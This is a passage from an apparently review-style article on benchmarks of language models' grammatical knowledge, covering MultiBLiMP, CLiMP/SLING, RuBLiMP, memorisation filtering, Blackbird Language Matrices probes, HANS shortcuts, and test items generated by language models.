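| Singular, after the verb | Singular | 0.992 | 0.982 |

Turkish allows either a plural verb (*oğlanlar yürüyorlar*) or a singular one (*oğlanlar yürüyor*) in "the boys are walking". When a plural subject comes first, the singular verb is about five times as common. Without the check, the program would have treated the plural verb as correct and the singular verb as an error. A model that had learned Turkish well would usually have preferred the singular verb and been marked wrong, while a model that wrongly applied the Dutch rule would have passed. The check removes these pairs but keeps those with singular subjects, which do require a singular verb.

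The program discards a type of agreement only if the counts show that the probability is significantly below 0.9. If there are too few examples to decide, it keeps the pairs and labels them uncertain. For 14 of the 101 languages, no type of agreement passed the test for certainty.

This procedure infers from a form's rarity in writing that it is ungrammatical, an inference Chomsky rejected. The inference is more defensible for agreement than for parasitic gaps, because verbs with plural subjects are so common that an acceptable alternative form would normally appear in the data. But the check can miss finer conditions on agreement. French participles agree with the subject after *être* ("be") but not after *avoir* ("have"), and the program does not distinguish the two verbs.

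### Results by language, size and training

The finished benchmark has 128,321 pairs. Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 language models on it, all open models because the method requires their probabilities. The table gives average accuracy for some of the models, with languages grouped by how common they are in a large collection of web pages. *Post-training* is the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and hold conversations.

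| Model | Rare languages | Middle group | Common languages | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 77.2% | 90.3% | 96.2% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 81.1% | 93.9% | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| The same after post-training | 80.3% | 93.1% | 96.9% | 89.3% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 78.3% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 90.2% |
| The same after post-training | 73.1% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 85.8% |

Larger models did better. The larger Llama model was significantly better than the smaller one in 48 languages and significantly worse in none. A language's frequency mattered more than this difference in size, since the smaller model did better on common languages than the larger one on rare ones.

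Post-training lowered accuracy by about 3.3 points on average, after controlling for model size and family. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models lost grammatical knowledge. White and Arase found that an instruction-trained Gemma model scored poorly when measured by log-probability, but did better than the version without instruction training when asked directly.

The researchers also tested Goldfish, a family of small models, each trained on at most a gigabyte of text in a single language. In 14 languages, a Goldfish model scored significantly higher than every large model. In Northern Sami, it scored 96.9%, while the best large model scored 72.5%. Faulty test pairs therefore do not fully explain the large models' low scores in rare languages, at least in those 14.

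Models' confidence in the correct verb also depended on two factors that have little to do with agreement. It was lower when the tokenizer split the correct verb into more pieces than the incorrect one, and when the model assigned the whole sentence a low probability. Attractors lowered confidence, but greater distance between subject and verb did not.

Some languages have too few pairs for a meaningful score. *Irish-BLiMP* (2025) objects that MultiBLiMP has only 28 pairs for Irish, so each pair is worth 3.6 percentage points. Gujarati has seven pairs, and every large model got them all right.

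### CLiMP and SLING

Chinese has no subject-verb agreement, so a Chinese benchmark has to test something else. For *CLiMP*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2021) translated BLiMP's vocabulary and wrote templates for 16 contrasts. One involves the *ba* construction, which puts the object before the verb. A CLiMP sentence with *ba* means "Wang threw away the bike". Its partner replaces *ba* with the passive marker *bei* and means "Wang was thrown away by the bike", which is absurd but not clearly ungrammatical.

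*SLING* (Song, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) reports that at least 19 of the first 50 *ba* pairs in CLiMP are faulty. Six have reversed labels. For example, "The report relocated the university" is labelled acceptable in CLiMP, and "The report was relocated by the university" is labelled unacceptable. In at least nine pairs, both sentences are acceptable, as with "Wu investigated the library" and "Wu was investigated by the library". In the other four, including one about Wang lifting a mouth, neither sentence makes sense.

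Some of CLiMP's problems came from translating BLiMP's vocabulary into Chinese. BLiMP lists six forms of *buy*, but Chinese verbs do not inflect, so all six become *mai*, with or without a separate marker. After Song and colleagues removed such repetitions, 1,272 of the 3,456 words CLiMP reported remained. In other templates, models had to choose between *himself* and *herself* after names like Ye Zi, which can belong to a man or a woman.

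Xiang and colleagues had checked their pairs with native speakers, who agreed with the labels 95.8% of the time. The researchers dropped any contrast with agreement below 85%, so the *ba* construction, with exactly 85.0%, stayed in. They later listed it among the hardest constructions for models. The faulty pairs weaken that conclusion but do not fully explain the low scores. One LSTM scored only 10%. Reversed labels in about an eighth of the pairs could not have caused that, so the LSTM must have usually scored the passive version higher.

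SLING has 38,000 pairs, based mainly on a Chinese treebank. The program that builds them usually puts phrases from the treebank into templates instead of using whole sentences, which makes the pairs less natural. For example, Chinese requires a *classifier* between a numeral and a noun, and different nouns take different classifiers. The program extracts a noun with its classifier, as in "one *ming* railway policeman", and replaces *ming* with a wrong classifier, *tiao*. Native speakers chose the intended sentence 97.1% of the time, but only after the researchers had revised two contrasts on which agreement had been 61% and 77%.

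They ran the same 18 models on both benchmarks.

| | CLiMP | SLING |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 70.1% | 69.7% |
| Spread across phenomena (standard deviation) | 13.2 points | 24.1 points |
| Best model | Chinese PERT, 81.2% | Chinese BERT, 84.8% |

The average score hardly changed, but the best model's score did, and SLING showed larger differences between what models could and could not do. It is hard to say how much of this comes from the treebank phrases, because the two benchmarks mostly test different constructions. SLING leaves out *ba* and *bei*, on the grounds that people disagree about such sentences depending on how easily they can imagine the event described, such as a mouth lifting someone.

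### Beyond agreement in Russian

For *RuBLiMP*, Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues (2024) altered complete Russian sentences from Wikipedia, news articles and books. Because these texts are not treebanks, a parser had to annotate them first. Linguists then wrote rules to produce 45 kinds of error, and the dataset has 1,000 pairs for each kind. In one pair, the original sentence is about an astronaut sleeping in zero gravity for the first time, and the altered version puts *zero gravity* in the wrong case. In another, the original is about someone sending a friend flowers every year, and the altered version uses the verb form for a single completed action.

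The researchers compared RuBLiMP with the Russian part of CLAMS, a benchmark made by translating Marvin and Linzen's template sentences. The 40,100 grammatical sentences in CLAMS use 126 different words and 70 syntactic patterns, while RuBLiMP's 28,000 pairs on syntax use about 57,900 words and 15,900 patterns. The researchers also examined CLAMS by hand. They judged 20% of the Russian pairs implausible and found that another 15% did not isolate the intended error. A model's accuracy on Russian agreement differed by up to 35 points between the two benchmarks.

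Pairs made from attested sentences can also be flawed. Twenty linguistics students checked about 50 RuBLiMP pairs of each kind and considered 94.35% valid on average. That is slightly lower than the 96.4% for BLiMP's template-generated pairs, though the checks were different.

### What a single edit cannot break

Many Russian sentences stay grammatical after a change, because word order is flexible and the same ending can mark several cases. Taktasheva and colleagues therefore restricted their rules to contexts where a change should produce an error. For example, they never changed the gender of a verb whose subject was a job title, since such nouns can take either gender. As a result, the method favours sentences in which one small change has a clear effect.

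Güven and colleagues ran into the same limit when they extended the method to words like *ever* and *anymore* in 33 languages. These words usually need a negation or a question, so a program can often make the sentence ungrammatical by removing the negation or turning the question into a statement. *Have you sent this to congress yet?* becomes \**You have sent this to congress yet*. *Ever* can also appear after *if*, as in *If she ever drinks milk again, I will be surprised*, but deleting *if* would also leave the two clauses unconnected. The researchers had to leave out conditionals and comparisons.

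These words are also too rare for MultiBLiMP's automatic procedure, so the researchers prepared each language separately. On the 28 languages the two benchmarks share, six models averaged 89.7% on the new pairs and 94.4% on MultiBLiMP. A simple model based on sequences of up to five words scored 63.2% on the new benchmark, so attested sentences can also contain shallow clues. The language models were less accurate on the pairs this simple model got wrong.

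Models that score high on agreement can still do badly on other parts of grammar. In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) tested 19 models on constructed pairs. The models averaged 95.1% on subject-verb agreement but only 15.3% on the vocative, the form for addressing someone. Standard Ukrainian requires *Olezhe* when addressing a man named Oleh, but the models usually preferred *Oleh*. The answer key follows the official standard, so the models may partly be reflecting less formal usage. But one model with extra training on Ukrainian reached 95.0% on the vocative after a correction for length, so models can learn the standard form.

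### Errors and genres in the source text

Native speakers of 17 languages checked samples of Güven and colleagues' pairs. In 9.6% of judgments, they said the pair lacked the intended contrast. The rate was 20% for German and 30% for English, where many words have a second meaning that can make the altered sentence acceptable. These figures probably overstate the share of bad pairs, because two-thirds of a typical sample were pairs that models had gotten most strongly right or wrong. Most problems came from the attested sentence, which was either already odd or contained an idiom that the change destroyed. The researchers then corrected or removed the faulty items.

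MultiBLiMP was only spot-checked, since full checks in 101 languages would have been too expensive. Few of its English pairs can be mislabeled, because several models score above 99% on them. In a language where the best model scores 80%, nobody can tell from the score how many errors come from the model and how many from the benchmark. *TatBLiMP* (2026), a smaller benchmark for Tatar, avoids this uncertainty by having a native speaker approve every pair, which takes much more work. About a quarter of its grammatical sentences come from published prose and poetry.

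Treebanks also contain more of some kinds of language than others. Jumelet and colleagues left out many collections of speech, poetry and learners' writing to keep the material consistent. MultiBLiMP therefore mainly tests edited prose, where agreement may be stricter than in conversation. It also overrepresents Indo-European languages, partly because they have more treebanks and partly because they tend to have this kind of agreement. In RuBLiMP, expressions of duration and repetition come mostly from news articles, so the effect of the construction cannot be separated from that of the genre.

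### Sentences the model may have read before

Wikipedia articles, news and digitised books are also common training material for language models. If a model has memorised the original sentence, it can assign the right verb a higher probability without having learned any grammar. Comparing the sentences in pairs does not remove this advantage, because only the original was in the training data. New template sentences avoid this problem because neither version was in the training data.

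Taktasheva and colleagues tried to remove such sentences with a method called *Min-K% Prob*. It rests on the idea that even the least predictable words of a memorised sentence will not surprise the model much. The method averages the log-probabilities of the K% of words that the model finds least probable:

Min-K%(s) = (1/m) Σ log p(w<sub>i</sub> | w<sub>1</sub> … w<sub>i−1</sub>),

where the sum covers only those *m* words. Take two five-word sentences with invented base-10 logarithms and K = 60, so that three words count.

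| | Log-probabilities of the words | Average of the lowest three |
|---|---|---|
| Probably new | −1, −4, −2, −5, −3 | −4 |
| Possibly memorised | −0.2, −0.5, −0.1, −1, −0.3 | −0.6 |

The researchers calculated this score for 25 models and kept only sentences whose score was below a threshold for every model. For each kind of error, they set the threshold so that 1,000 pairs remained.

They measured the effect by comparing accuracy on the filtered pairs with accuracy on a random sample of the unfiltered ones. Accuracy was lower on the filtered pairs for 23 of the 25 models, by 2.9 to 12 points depending on the model and K. With K = 60, which they used for the final benchmark, the average drop was about 7 points. The other two models were already close to chance.

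The drop does not prove that the models had memorised the removed sentences. Taktasheva and colleagues acknowledge that the filter also removes predictable sentences that a model has never read, and keeps sentences with rare words. The MultiBLiMP results suggest that sentences with rare words would be harder even without memorisation. The differences between models also fit this explanation. Seven of the models were Russian models trained on Wikipedia and news, and most of them also on books, the same kinds of text that RuBLiMP uses. With K = 30, they lost 4.3 points on average, while the other models that lost accuracy fell by about 7.5. If memorisation were the main cause, the Russian models would probably have lost more. They may have lost less because they cope better with difficult Russian.

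Another comparison comes from Romanian, where Popa and colleagues tested the same models on MultiBLiMP and on pairs they constructed themselves. Of the constructed pairs, the table includes only those that test agreement.

| Model | Constructed pairs | MultiBLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERT | 97.6% | 98% |
| RoGPT2 | 95.5% | 95% |
| GPT-BERT, trained on video captions | 67.5% | 71% |
| GPT-2, trained on video captions | 65.2% | 68% |

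RoBERT and RoGPT2 were trained on large collections of text that could have included the treebank's sentences. The other two models were trained only on captions from children's videos, which are unlikely to contain many of those sentences. The caption models scored somewhat higher on the attested agreement pairs than on the constructed ones, while RoBERT and RoGPT2 scored almost the same on both. These results show no sign that memorisation raised the scores, but the evidence is limited because RoBERT and RoGPT2 had little room to improve and the constructed pairs cover more kinds of agreement.

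Filtering cannot protect a benchmark for long. RuBLiMP's filter covers only 25 models, and developers may train later models on the same source texts or on the published benchmark. Taktasheva and colleagues suggest regularly generating new pairs from other text, but this works only as long as testers can find text that people wrote.

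## Passives in French and Italian, and training on one kind of sentence to be tested on another

Benchmarks of attested sentences usually differ from benchmarks of constructed ones in more than the source of their sentences, as SLING and CLiMP do. Samo and Merlo changed only the source and kept the grammatical construction and the task the same. They trained a small network on each kind of sentence and tested it on both.

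In the passive, the object of an active sentence becomes the subject, so *The boy finds the key* becomes *The key is found by the boy*. The *agent*, the one who acts, moves from the subject into a phrase with *by*, which the speaker can leave out. Samo and Merlo chose the passive because most verbs with an object allow it in French and Italian, as in English, so its use depends little on the particular verb.

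### A pattern with one sentence missing

The task is a puzzle called a Blackbird Language Matrix. It imitates Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from 1938 in which people work out the rule behind a series of shapes and choose the shape that completes it. In the language version, seven sentences follow a pattern, and the solver chooses the eighth from a list. *Blackbird Language Matrices* (Merlo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such puzzles for seven grammatical phenomena. Each wrong answer breaks a known rule, so a mistake indicates whether the solver missed the grammar or the order of the series.

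Sentences in the passive puzzle alternate between questions and statements, between two participants and one, and between active and passive. The table shows one attested and one generated French puzzle in translation, with two long sentences shortened.

| | Pattern | Attested | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Active question with object | What does the acronym NASA mean? | Does the boy throw the stone? |
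| 2 | Active statement with object | Their album *No Dice* got an excellent reception. | The team congratulates the winner. |
| 3 | Active question, no object | How long does the journey from Tokyo to Niigata take? | Does the team cost? |
| 4 | Active statement, no object | Bryon Anthony McCane was born in 1976 … | The singer sings. |
| 5 | Passive question with agent | Rotary engines were produced by whom? | How is the scene described by the writer? |
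| 6 | Passive statement with agent | Uber was founded by Garrett Camp … in 2009. | A book is written by the author. |
| 7 | Passive question, no agent | In which French province is cognac produced? | When was the music composed? |
| 8 | ? | ? | ? |

The missing sentence is a passive statement without an agent. These are the five candidates in French, again with the long ones shortened:

| Pattern | Attested | Generated |
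|---|---|---|
| Passive statement, no agent (correct) | *Le château est ensuite vendu plusieurs fois* ("The castle is then sold several times") | *Les données ont été analysées* ("The data were analysed") |
| Passive statement with agent | *Les travaux furent dirigés par …* ("The works were directed by …") | *La langue est apprise par l'étudiant* ("The language is learned by the student") |
| Active statement, no object | *… je n'y retourne pas …* ("I'm not going back there") | *Le programmeur code* ("The programmer codes") |
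| Active statement with object | *… il signe son premier contrat …* ("he signs his first contract") | *Le parent paie la facture* ("The parent pays the bill") |
| Question | *Quel âge a le Soleil ?* ("How old is the Sun?") | *Quand le colis a-t-il été reçu ?* ("When was the package received?") |

The attested sentences come from Universal Dependencies treebanks of news, reviews, legal texts and encyclopedias. The researchers used a program to search for sentences with the right combination of subject, object and agent and no second main verb, and checked samples of the results by hand.

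For the other version, they used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to write simple English sentences with common words, turn each one into the eight patterns, and translate the results. A native speaker of Italian who is proficient in French checked all 4,000 sentences in each language and corrected 43 in French and 64 in Italian. Some odd sentences remained, such as *L'équipe coûte-t-elle ?* ("Does the team cost?").

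### A small network trained on sentence averages

ELECTRA, a language model that Google released in 2020, represents each word or piece of a word as a list of 768 numbers. Samo and Merlo averaged the lists for each sentence into a single list, called a *sentence embedding*. They trained only a small network on top of ELECTRA to solve the puzzles. Researchers call such a network a *probe* because they use it to find out what information the embeddings contain.

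In the version that Merlo and colleagues describe, the probe receives the seven embeddings joined end to end, 5,376 numbers in all. Three layers reduce these to 768 numbers, which form the predicted embedding of the missing sentence. The probe then chooses the candidate whose embedding is most similar to the prediction.

During training, each wrong candidate adds a penalty unless its similarity score is at least 1 below that of the correct one:

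penalty = max(0, 1 − score of correct answer + score of wrong answer).

Suppose the correct answer scores 2.0 and two wrong ones score 1.7 and 0.4. The first wrong answer adds a penalty of 1 − 2.0 + 1.7 = 0.7. The second adds none, because 1 − 2.0 + 0.4 is negative. Training adjusts the probe to reduce the total penalty.

For each language and source, Samo and Merlo made 2,000 puzzles, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. They reported F1, which here is the share of puzzles solved, because the probe chooses one answer per puzzle and only one is correct. Random guessing would score about 0.20. The table gives the scores with ELECTRA models made for French and Italian.

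| Training sentences | Test sentences | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Generated | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Attested | Attested | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Generated | Attested | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Attested | Generated | Above 0.62 | About 0.77 |

A probe trained on synthetic sentences solved synthetic puzzles almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on natural ones. A probe trained on natural sentences did about as well on synthetic puzzles as on natural ones, or better. Samo and Merlo concluded that natural sentences, with their varied words and extra phrases, lead the probe to learn the abstract pattern, while synthetic sentences lead it to rely on peculiarities of how they were constructed. They see this as support for using natural data to evaluate language models.

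### Origin or variety?

The drop from 1.00 to 0.29 is large and occurs in both languages, but the two sets differ in more than origin. The generated French statements in the example have three to six words, and the attested ones have seven or more. The attested sentences also contain names, dates and several tenses. Samo and Merlo attribute the benefit to this variety, but they had asked DeepSeek for simple sentences, and a language model could also produce varied ones if asked.

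Merlo and colleagues provide some evidence about the effect of variety alone. They made three types of puzzle, ranging from ones that repeat the same words throughout to ones whose sentences share hardly any words. One set used verbs like *load*, which can be used in both *load the truck with hay* and *load hay onto the truck*. Training on the least varied puzzles and testing on the most varied ones gave the lowest score, though it was still above 0.40. A mismatch in variety can therefore lower scores even when all the sentences were produced in the same way.

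More varied training data did not reliably help, contrary to what Merlo and colleagues had expected. On agreement puzzles, probes trained on the least varied type often did best, even when tested on the others. Varied training puzzles became more useful when the researchers added a component that first compressed each sentence to five numbers, which helped bring out its structure. These experiments varied only the words, not sentence length or the number of extra phrases, so they do not establish what caused the drop for passives.

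Sentence length may have a separate effect. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes recover grammatical relations less accurately when the related words are further apart or more deeply embedded. This could make the attested puzzles harder regardless of which sentences the probe was trained on.

### A word that gives away the answer

The printed examples suggest a more specific explanation. In the generated French and Italian puzzles, the correct answer is the only statement containing *été* or *stato* ("been"), as in *Les données ont été analysées* and *Lo strumento è stato suonato* ("The instrument was played"). The passives with an agent are in the present tense, as in *La langue est apprise par l'étudiant*. The English example also has a correct answer in the past tense, *The plants were watered*, and a wrong answer with an agent in the present tense, *The news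 is reported by the speaker*.

If the rest of the generated data follows this pattern, a probe can solve every puzzle by choosing the candidate that contains *été* and has no question mark. This shortcut would fail on attested sentences, where *Le château est ensuite vendu* is correct without *été* and *Uber a été fondé par …* has both *été* and an agent. Training on attested sentences would not favor this shortcut. That difference would produce the observed results even if natural sentences had no general advantage, since asking DeepSeek for both tenses could correct the fault.

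The probe may also have scored almost perfectly by remembering correct answers from training. The researchers kept training and test puzzles separate, but they had only 500 generated sentences of each pattern. To make 2,000 puzzles, they had to use each correct answer four times on average. If they drew the sentences at random, about 96% of the correct answers in the test puzzles had already been correct answers in training.

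The probe also does not need the seven sentences that set up the puzzle. All the puzzles follow the same template, so the correct answer is always a passive statement without an agent. A probe could learn to recognise such statements and ignore the context. This applies to both kinds of data, so it does not explain the difference between them, but it makes success weak evidence that the probe has worked out the pattern.

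### An English model for French and Italian

Samo and Merlo repeated the experiment with a version of ELECTRA that they call multilingual. The results were similar, with a score of 0.99 in French after training on attested sentences and testing on generated ones. But the model they name is Google's standard ELECTRA. Clark and Luong (2020) described the released models as "currently English-only" in *More Efficient NLP Model Pre-training with ELECTRA*, and the model's Hugging Face page, *ELECTRA*, also lists its language as English.

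The comparison therefore provides no evidence about multilingual models, but it does show that a model trained on English can supply nearly everything the probe needs to solve generated French puzzles. The model may have picked up some French from quotations and names, but the probe more likely relied on visible signs such as *été*, *par* ("by") and the question mark. With both versions, the probe seldom chose the question by mistake, as expected when a question mark identifies it.

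The French model's training text dates mainly from the 18th to the 20th century, according to the Bavarian State Library's *dbmdz ELECTRA models*. This may be one reason the score on attested puzzles was lower in French than in Italian, since the French sentences include modern news and reviews.

A probe's success also doesn't show that the language model itself would succeed. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared how much syntax simple probes could recover from models with the models' scores on English minimal pairs, and found that one did not predict the other. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025) gave Italian matrices directly to four language models. Even with a solved example, the best F1 score was 0.41 on agreement and 0.19 on verbs like *break*. These puzzles were different from the passive ones, and the low scores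 may reflect trouble with the puzzle format rather than with Italian.

Samo and Merlo's results support a narrower conclusion about the choice of test sentences than the one they draw. When a probe is trained on constructed sentences, its score on other constructed sentences may not hold for ordinary text. Minimal-pair benchmarks such as BLiMP don't require training a probe, so the drop from 1.00 to 0.29 is not evidence against them.

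### How to separate the explanations

An experiment could vary origin and complexity independently, using four sets of sentences:

| | Short and simple | Long and varied |
|---|---|---|
| Attested | Short treebank sentences, such as *Chi possiede la Saab?* ("Who owns the Saab?") | Ordinary treebank sentences |
| Generated | The existing DeepSeek sentences | New sentences matched to the treebank in length, tense and vocabulary |

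Researchers would train a probe on each set and test each probe on all four sets. If origin matters, the probe trained on long generated sentences should do worse on ordinary treebank sentences than the probe trained on treebank sentences. If variety matters instead, those two probes should do about equally well on treebank sentences, and the probe trained on short attested sentences should fail on long ones.

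The experiment would also need to balance the tenses and ensure that training and test puzzles share no sentences. A run without the seven context sentences would show whether the probe uses them. Treebanks may not contain enough short passives of every pattern. The researchers could shorten longer ones, but those sentences would then be partly constructed.

### Constructed sentences that exposed a shortcut

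An earlier study found the reverse, that models did well on an ordinary test set but failed on constructed sentences. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a task called *natural language inference*. Researchers usually trained and tested models for this task on MNLI, a collection of about 400,000 sentence pairs made with the help of crowd workers.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models used a shortcut, answering "follows" whenever all the words of the second sentence also appeared in the first. The shortcut gives the right answer for *The judge was paid by the actor* and *The actor paid the judge*, but the wrong one if the first sentence is *The actor was paid by the judge*. The MNLI training data had 2,158 examples that supported the shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it, so the shortcut would seldom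 cause errors on a test set from the same source.

They therefore built HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs from 30 templates. The shortcut, or a narrower version of it, gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. The four models they tested did well on MNLI, with BERT at 84%. On the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails, most scores were below 10%, although guessing would yield 50%. BERT never labelled *The doctor saw the lawyer* as not implying *The lawyer saw the doctor*.

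Crowd workers got 76% of the template examples right and three linguists 97%, so the templates were not simply too hard. The crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the shortcut worked. BERT's good results on subject-verb agreement also suggest that it could tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that training on MNLI had not done enough to make BERT use that ability.

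When the researchers added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. BERT's score on MNLI hardly changed (84.4%), but the score of the simplest model, which ignores word order, fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. To check whether the models had only memorised the templates, the researchers left some types of pairs out of training. BERT did well on some of these types but failed every example in which a passive sentence implied the active one. It had been trained only on passives that did not imply the active sentence, and probably learned to answer "does not follow" for all passives.

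McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on another group's constructed sentences, which used different words and made comparisons, as in *the cat is not more nasty than the dog*. The extra training helped greatly with short sentences but only modestly with long ones, which they attribute to the shortness of most HANS sentences. This is another sign that constructed training sentences can teach something useful beyond their own templates, but that length limits how far the learning extends.

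### Do generated examples make shortcuts worse?

If the problem lies in the training data, examples written by a language model might make it worse, because the model could exaggerate patterns in the data it learned from. Samo and Merlo cite *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) as partly in line with their own results. But Zhang and Pavlick expected generated examples to strengthen the shortcuts, and found no consistent evidence that they did.

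They trained one copy of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 to write examples in the style of MNLI. They trained a second copy on the inference task, first with between zero and 391,722 original examples, then with up to 73,080 more, either original or generated. If generated examples made the model rely more on the shortcut, MNLI scores should have risen while HANS scores fell. This clearly happened for only one of the six starting points, the model first trained on 20,000 examples. HANS scores also fell for the model that had seen all the original data, but not steadily as the number of generated examples grew. In most settings, adding original data helped HANS scores more, or hurt them less, than adding generated data.

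As a control, the researchers selected generated examples in which the shortcut always worked. Accuracy on the HANS pairs that contradict the shortcut then fell towards zero, so the experiment could detect the effect when the bias was strong enough.

The make-up of the generated data helps explain the mild result. Among examples labelled "follows", the share whose second sentence used only words from the first rose from 1.6% in the original data to 3.9% in the generated data. Such overlap also became about twice as common among examples with other labels, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The shortcut therefore came up more often but was hardly more reliable, since about 90% of overlapping examples were labelled "follows" in the original data and about 92% in the generated data. Zhang and Pavlick tested only one task and one fairly small model, and other biases may grow more.

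### Adding rare constructions to the training text

Generated text can also supply constructions that a model would otherwise rarely see. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) tested whether adding such text would improve results on the BLiMP paradigms where models score below chance. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text and chose the nine paradigms with the worst results. For each paradigm, they trained a new model after replacing 1% of the web text with text from GPT-OSS, a 120-billion-parameter language model.

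Unlike Samo and Merlo, they asked GPT-OSS for varied text. Each prompt specified a genre, such as sports or legal writing, some words to include, and a template for one target sentence. The model then wrote a whole document around that sentence. The million tokens for each paradigm contained only about 3,000 target sentences.

Accuracy rose in eight of the nine paradigms, by up to 48.5 points. The table uses invented examples of the acceptable sentences. The middle column is the average for the eight models whose generated text had a different target, which helps separate the effect of the target sentences from the effect of generated text in general.

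| Type of sentence | Web text only | Text with other targets | Text with this target |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Only the students who Ann taught have ever sung* | 20.9% | 34.2% | 69.4% |
| *It's herself that Ann praised* | 37.2% | 40.5% | 78.9% |
| *Every child was there waiting* | 23.4% | 13.4% | 51.8% |
| *Ann will sell which boat?* | 45.3% | 43.2% | 63.2% |
| *Which boat did Ann build and Tom sell?* | 46.5% | 46.6% | 62.4% |
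| *Ann knows who the man that laughed resembles* | 23.8% | 27.0% | 41.2% |
| *Has Ann ever sung?* | 30.8% | 28.8% | 44.2% |
| *Who did Ann's visiting Spain annoy?* | 40.4% | 42.2% | 52.2% |
| *The girls who know Tom praised themselves* | 49.0% | 48.2% | 46.0% |

Most of the gains remain in this stricter comparison, although the largest falls from 48.5 to about 35 points. Two of the eight improved paradigms are still below 50%, and two more are barely above it. In the one paradigm that did not improve, the model has to connect *themselves* with *the girls* even though *Tom* is nearer. Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that learning this might take many more examples. The average over all of BLiMP generally stayed the same or rose slightly.

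They conclude that the failures come mainly from a lack of suitable examples, not from the design of the model. With generated text, about 30 target sentences were enough to raise the small model's score to 72.3% on sentences like *It's herself that Ann praised*. More web text does not help as much. A model trained on a hundred times as much web text still scored 36.2%, and the largest Llama 3 model scored 49.6%.

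Such fast learning may also mean that the model learned something simpler than the rule for reflexive pronouns. The unacceptable partner of this sentence is \**It's herself that praised Ann*. To choose correctly, a model only has to learn that a noun, not a verb, follows *It's herself that*. The template given to GPT-OSS puts the words in this order, so the generated text contains the sequence that BLiMP tests. The 200 sentences that Lan and colleagues added to their training text for parasitic gaps raised the same doubt.

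BLiMP's test sentences are also constructed, so training on one kind of synthetic sentence improved results on another. Researchers could test whether the improvement extends to attested sentences by searching a corpus for examples like *It was himself he blamed*, and by testing the same rule in word orders absent from the generated text.

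## Test items written or checked by language models

Merlo's group had a language model write sentences and a person check them. Some researchers now have a language model do the checking too. A model that writes or checks test items has learned from much the same text as the models being tested, so it may have the same gaps in its knowledge.

### Reading tests rewritten by GPT-4

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) compares items written by people with items written by a language model for two reading tests based on Wikipedia passages. CondaQA's questions are about what follows from a negated statement, and DROP's require counting, adding or comparing numbers. Neither is a grammar test, though CondaQA comes close because the reader must work out what a word like *not* or *without* applies to.

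Both tests include altered items that work much like minimal pairs. One CondaQA passage says that a fire destroyed nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car. In the altered version the guitar burns too, which changes the answer to a question about whether he could play it afterwards.

The researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo for new questions and alterations. One of them checked 16 results at a time against the original guidelines and revised the prompt. The instructions once given to crowd workers made poor prompts for CondaQA, where at most a quarter of the first questions were valid. It worked better to request eight questions per passage and have the model discard those that missed the negation or merely restated it. Tricks did not carry over from one test to the other. Adding examples of types of reasoning to the prompt raised the share of valid DROP questions from 44% to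 75%, but lowered it from 81% to 38% for CondaQA. With the best prompts, larger samples of 100 or more gave these results:

| Generated item | Valid |
|---|---|
| CondaQA question | 72.8% |
| CondaQA passage, negation reworded | 96.5% |
| CondaQA passage, negation removed | 98.2% |
| CondaQA passage, something else negated | 88.6% |
| DROP question | 88.7% |
| DROP question with an extra step of reasoning | 65.0% |
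| DROP passage with events in a different order | 86.0% |

Sixteen language-processing researchers compared items generated by GPT-4 Turbo with items written by crowd workers. They judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human-written ones. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. Gill and colleagues think the crowd workers had interpreted the guidelines more freely. On validity alone, GPT-4 Turbo would have been an acceptable replacement for the crowd workers.

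However, the generated questions were easier. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for CondaQA and, for DROP, a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
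| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The average gain is about 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. Models from other companies also gained, so the effect is not just GPT-4 Turbo doing well on its own questions. The generated CondaQA questions were also shorter, averaging 18 words compared with 27 for the crowd workers' questions. For a passage saying that adult manatees lack incisors, canines and premolars, GPT-4 Turbo wrote, "If someone discovered a canine tooth, could it belong to an adult manatee?" The crowd worker's question was about the skull of an unknown animal that turns out to have premolars.

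The DROP gap probably exaggerates the difference between human and machine authors. The people who wrote DROP had to find questions that an older program could not answer, but GPT-4 Turbo did not have to meet this requirement. The human questions in this comparison were also harder than usual for DROP. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them but 83.1 on 1,000 questions sampled from the DROP test set, close to its 84.8 on the generated questions. Gill and colleagues also removed generated questions on which fewer than two out of three people gave the same answer, but they did not apply this filter to the human questions.

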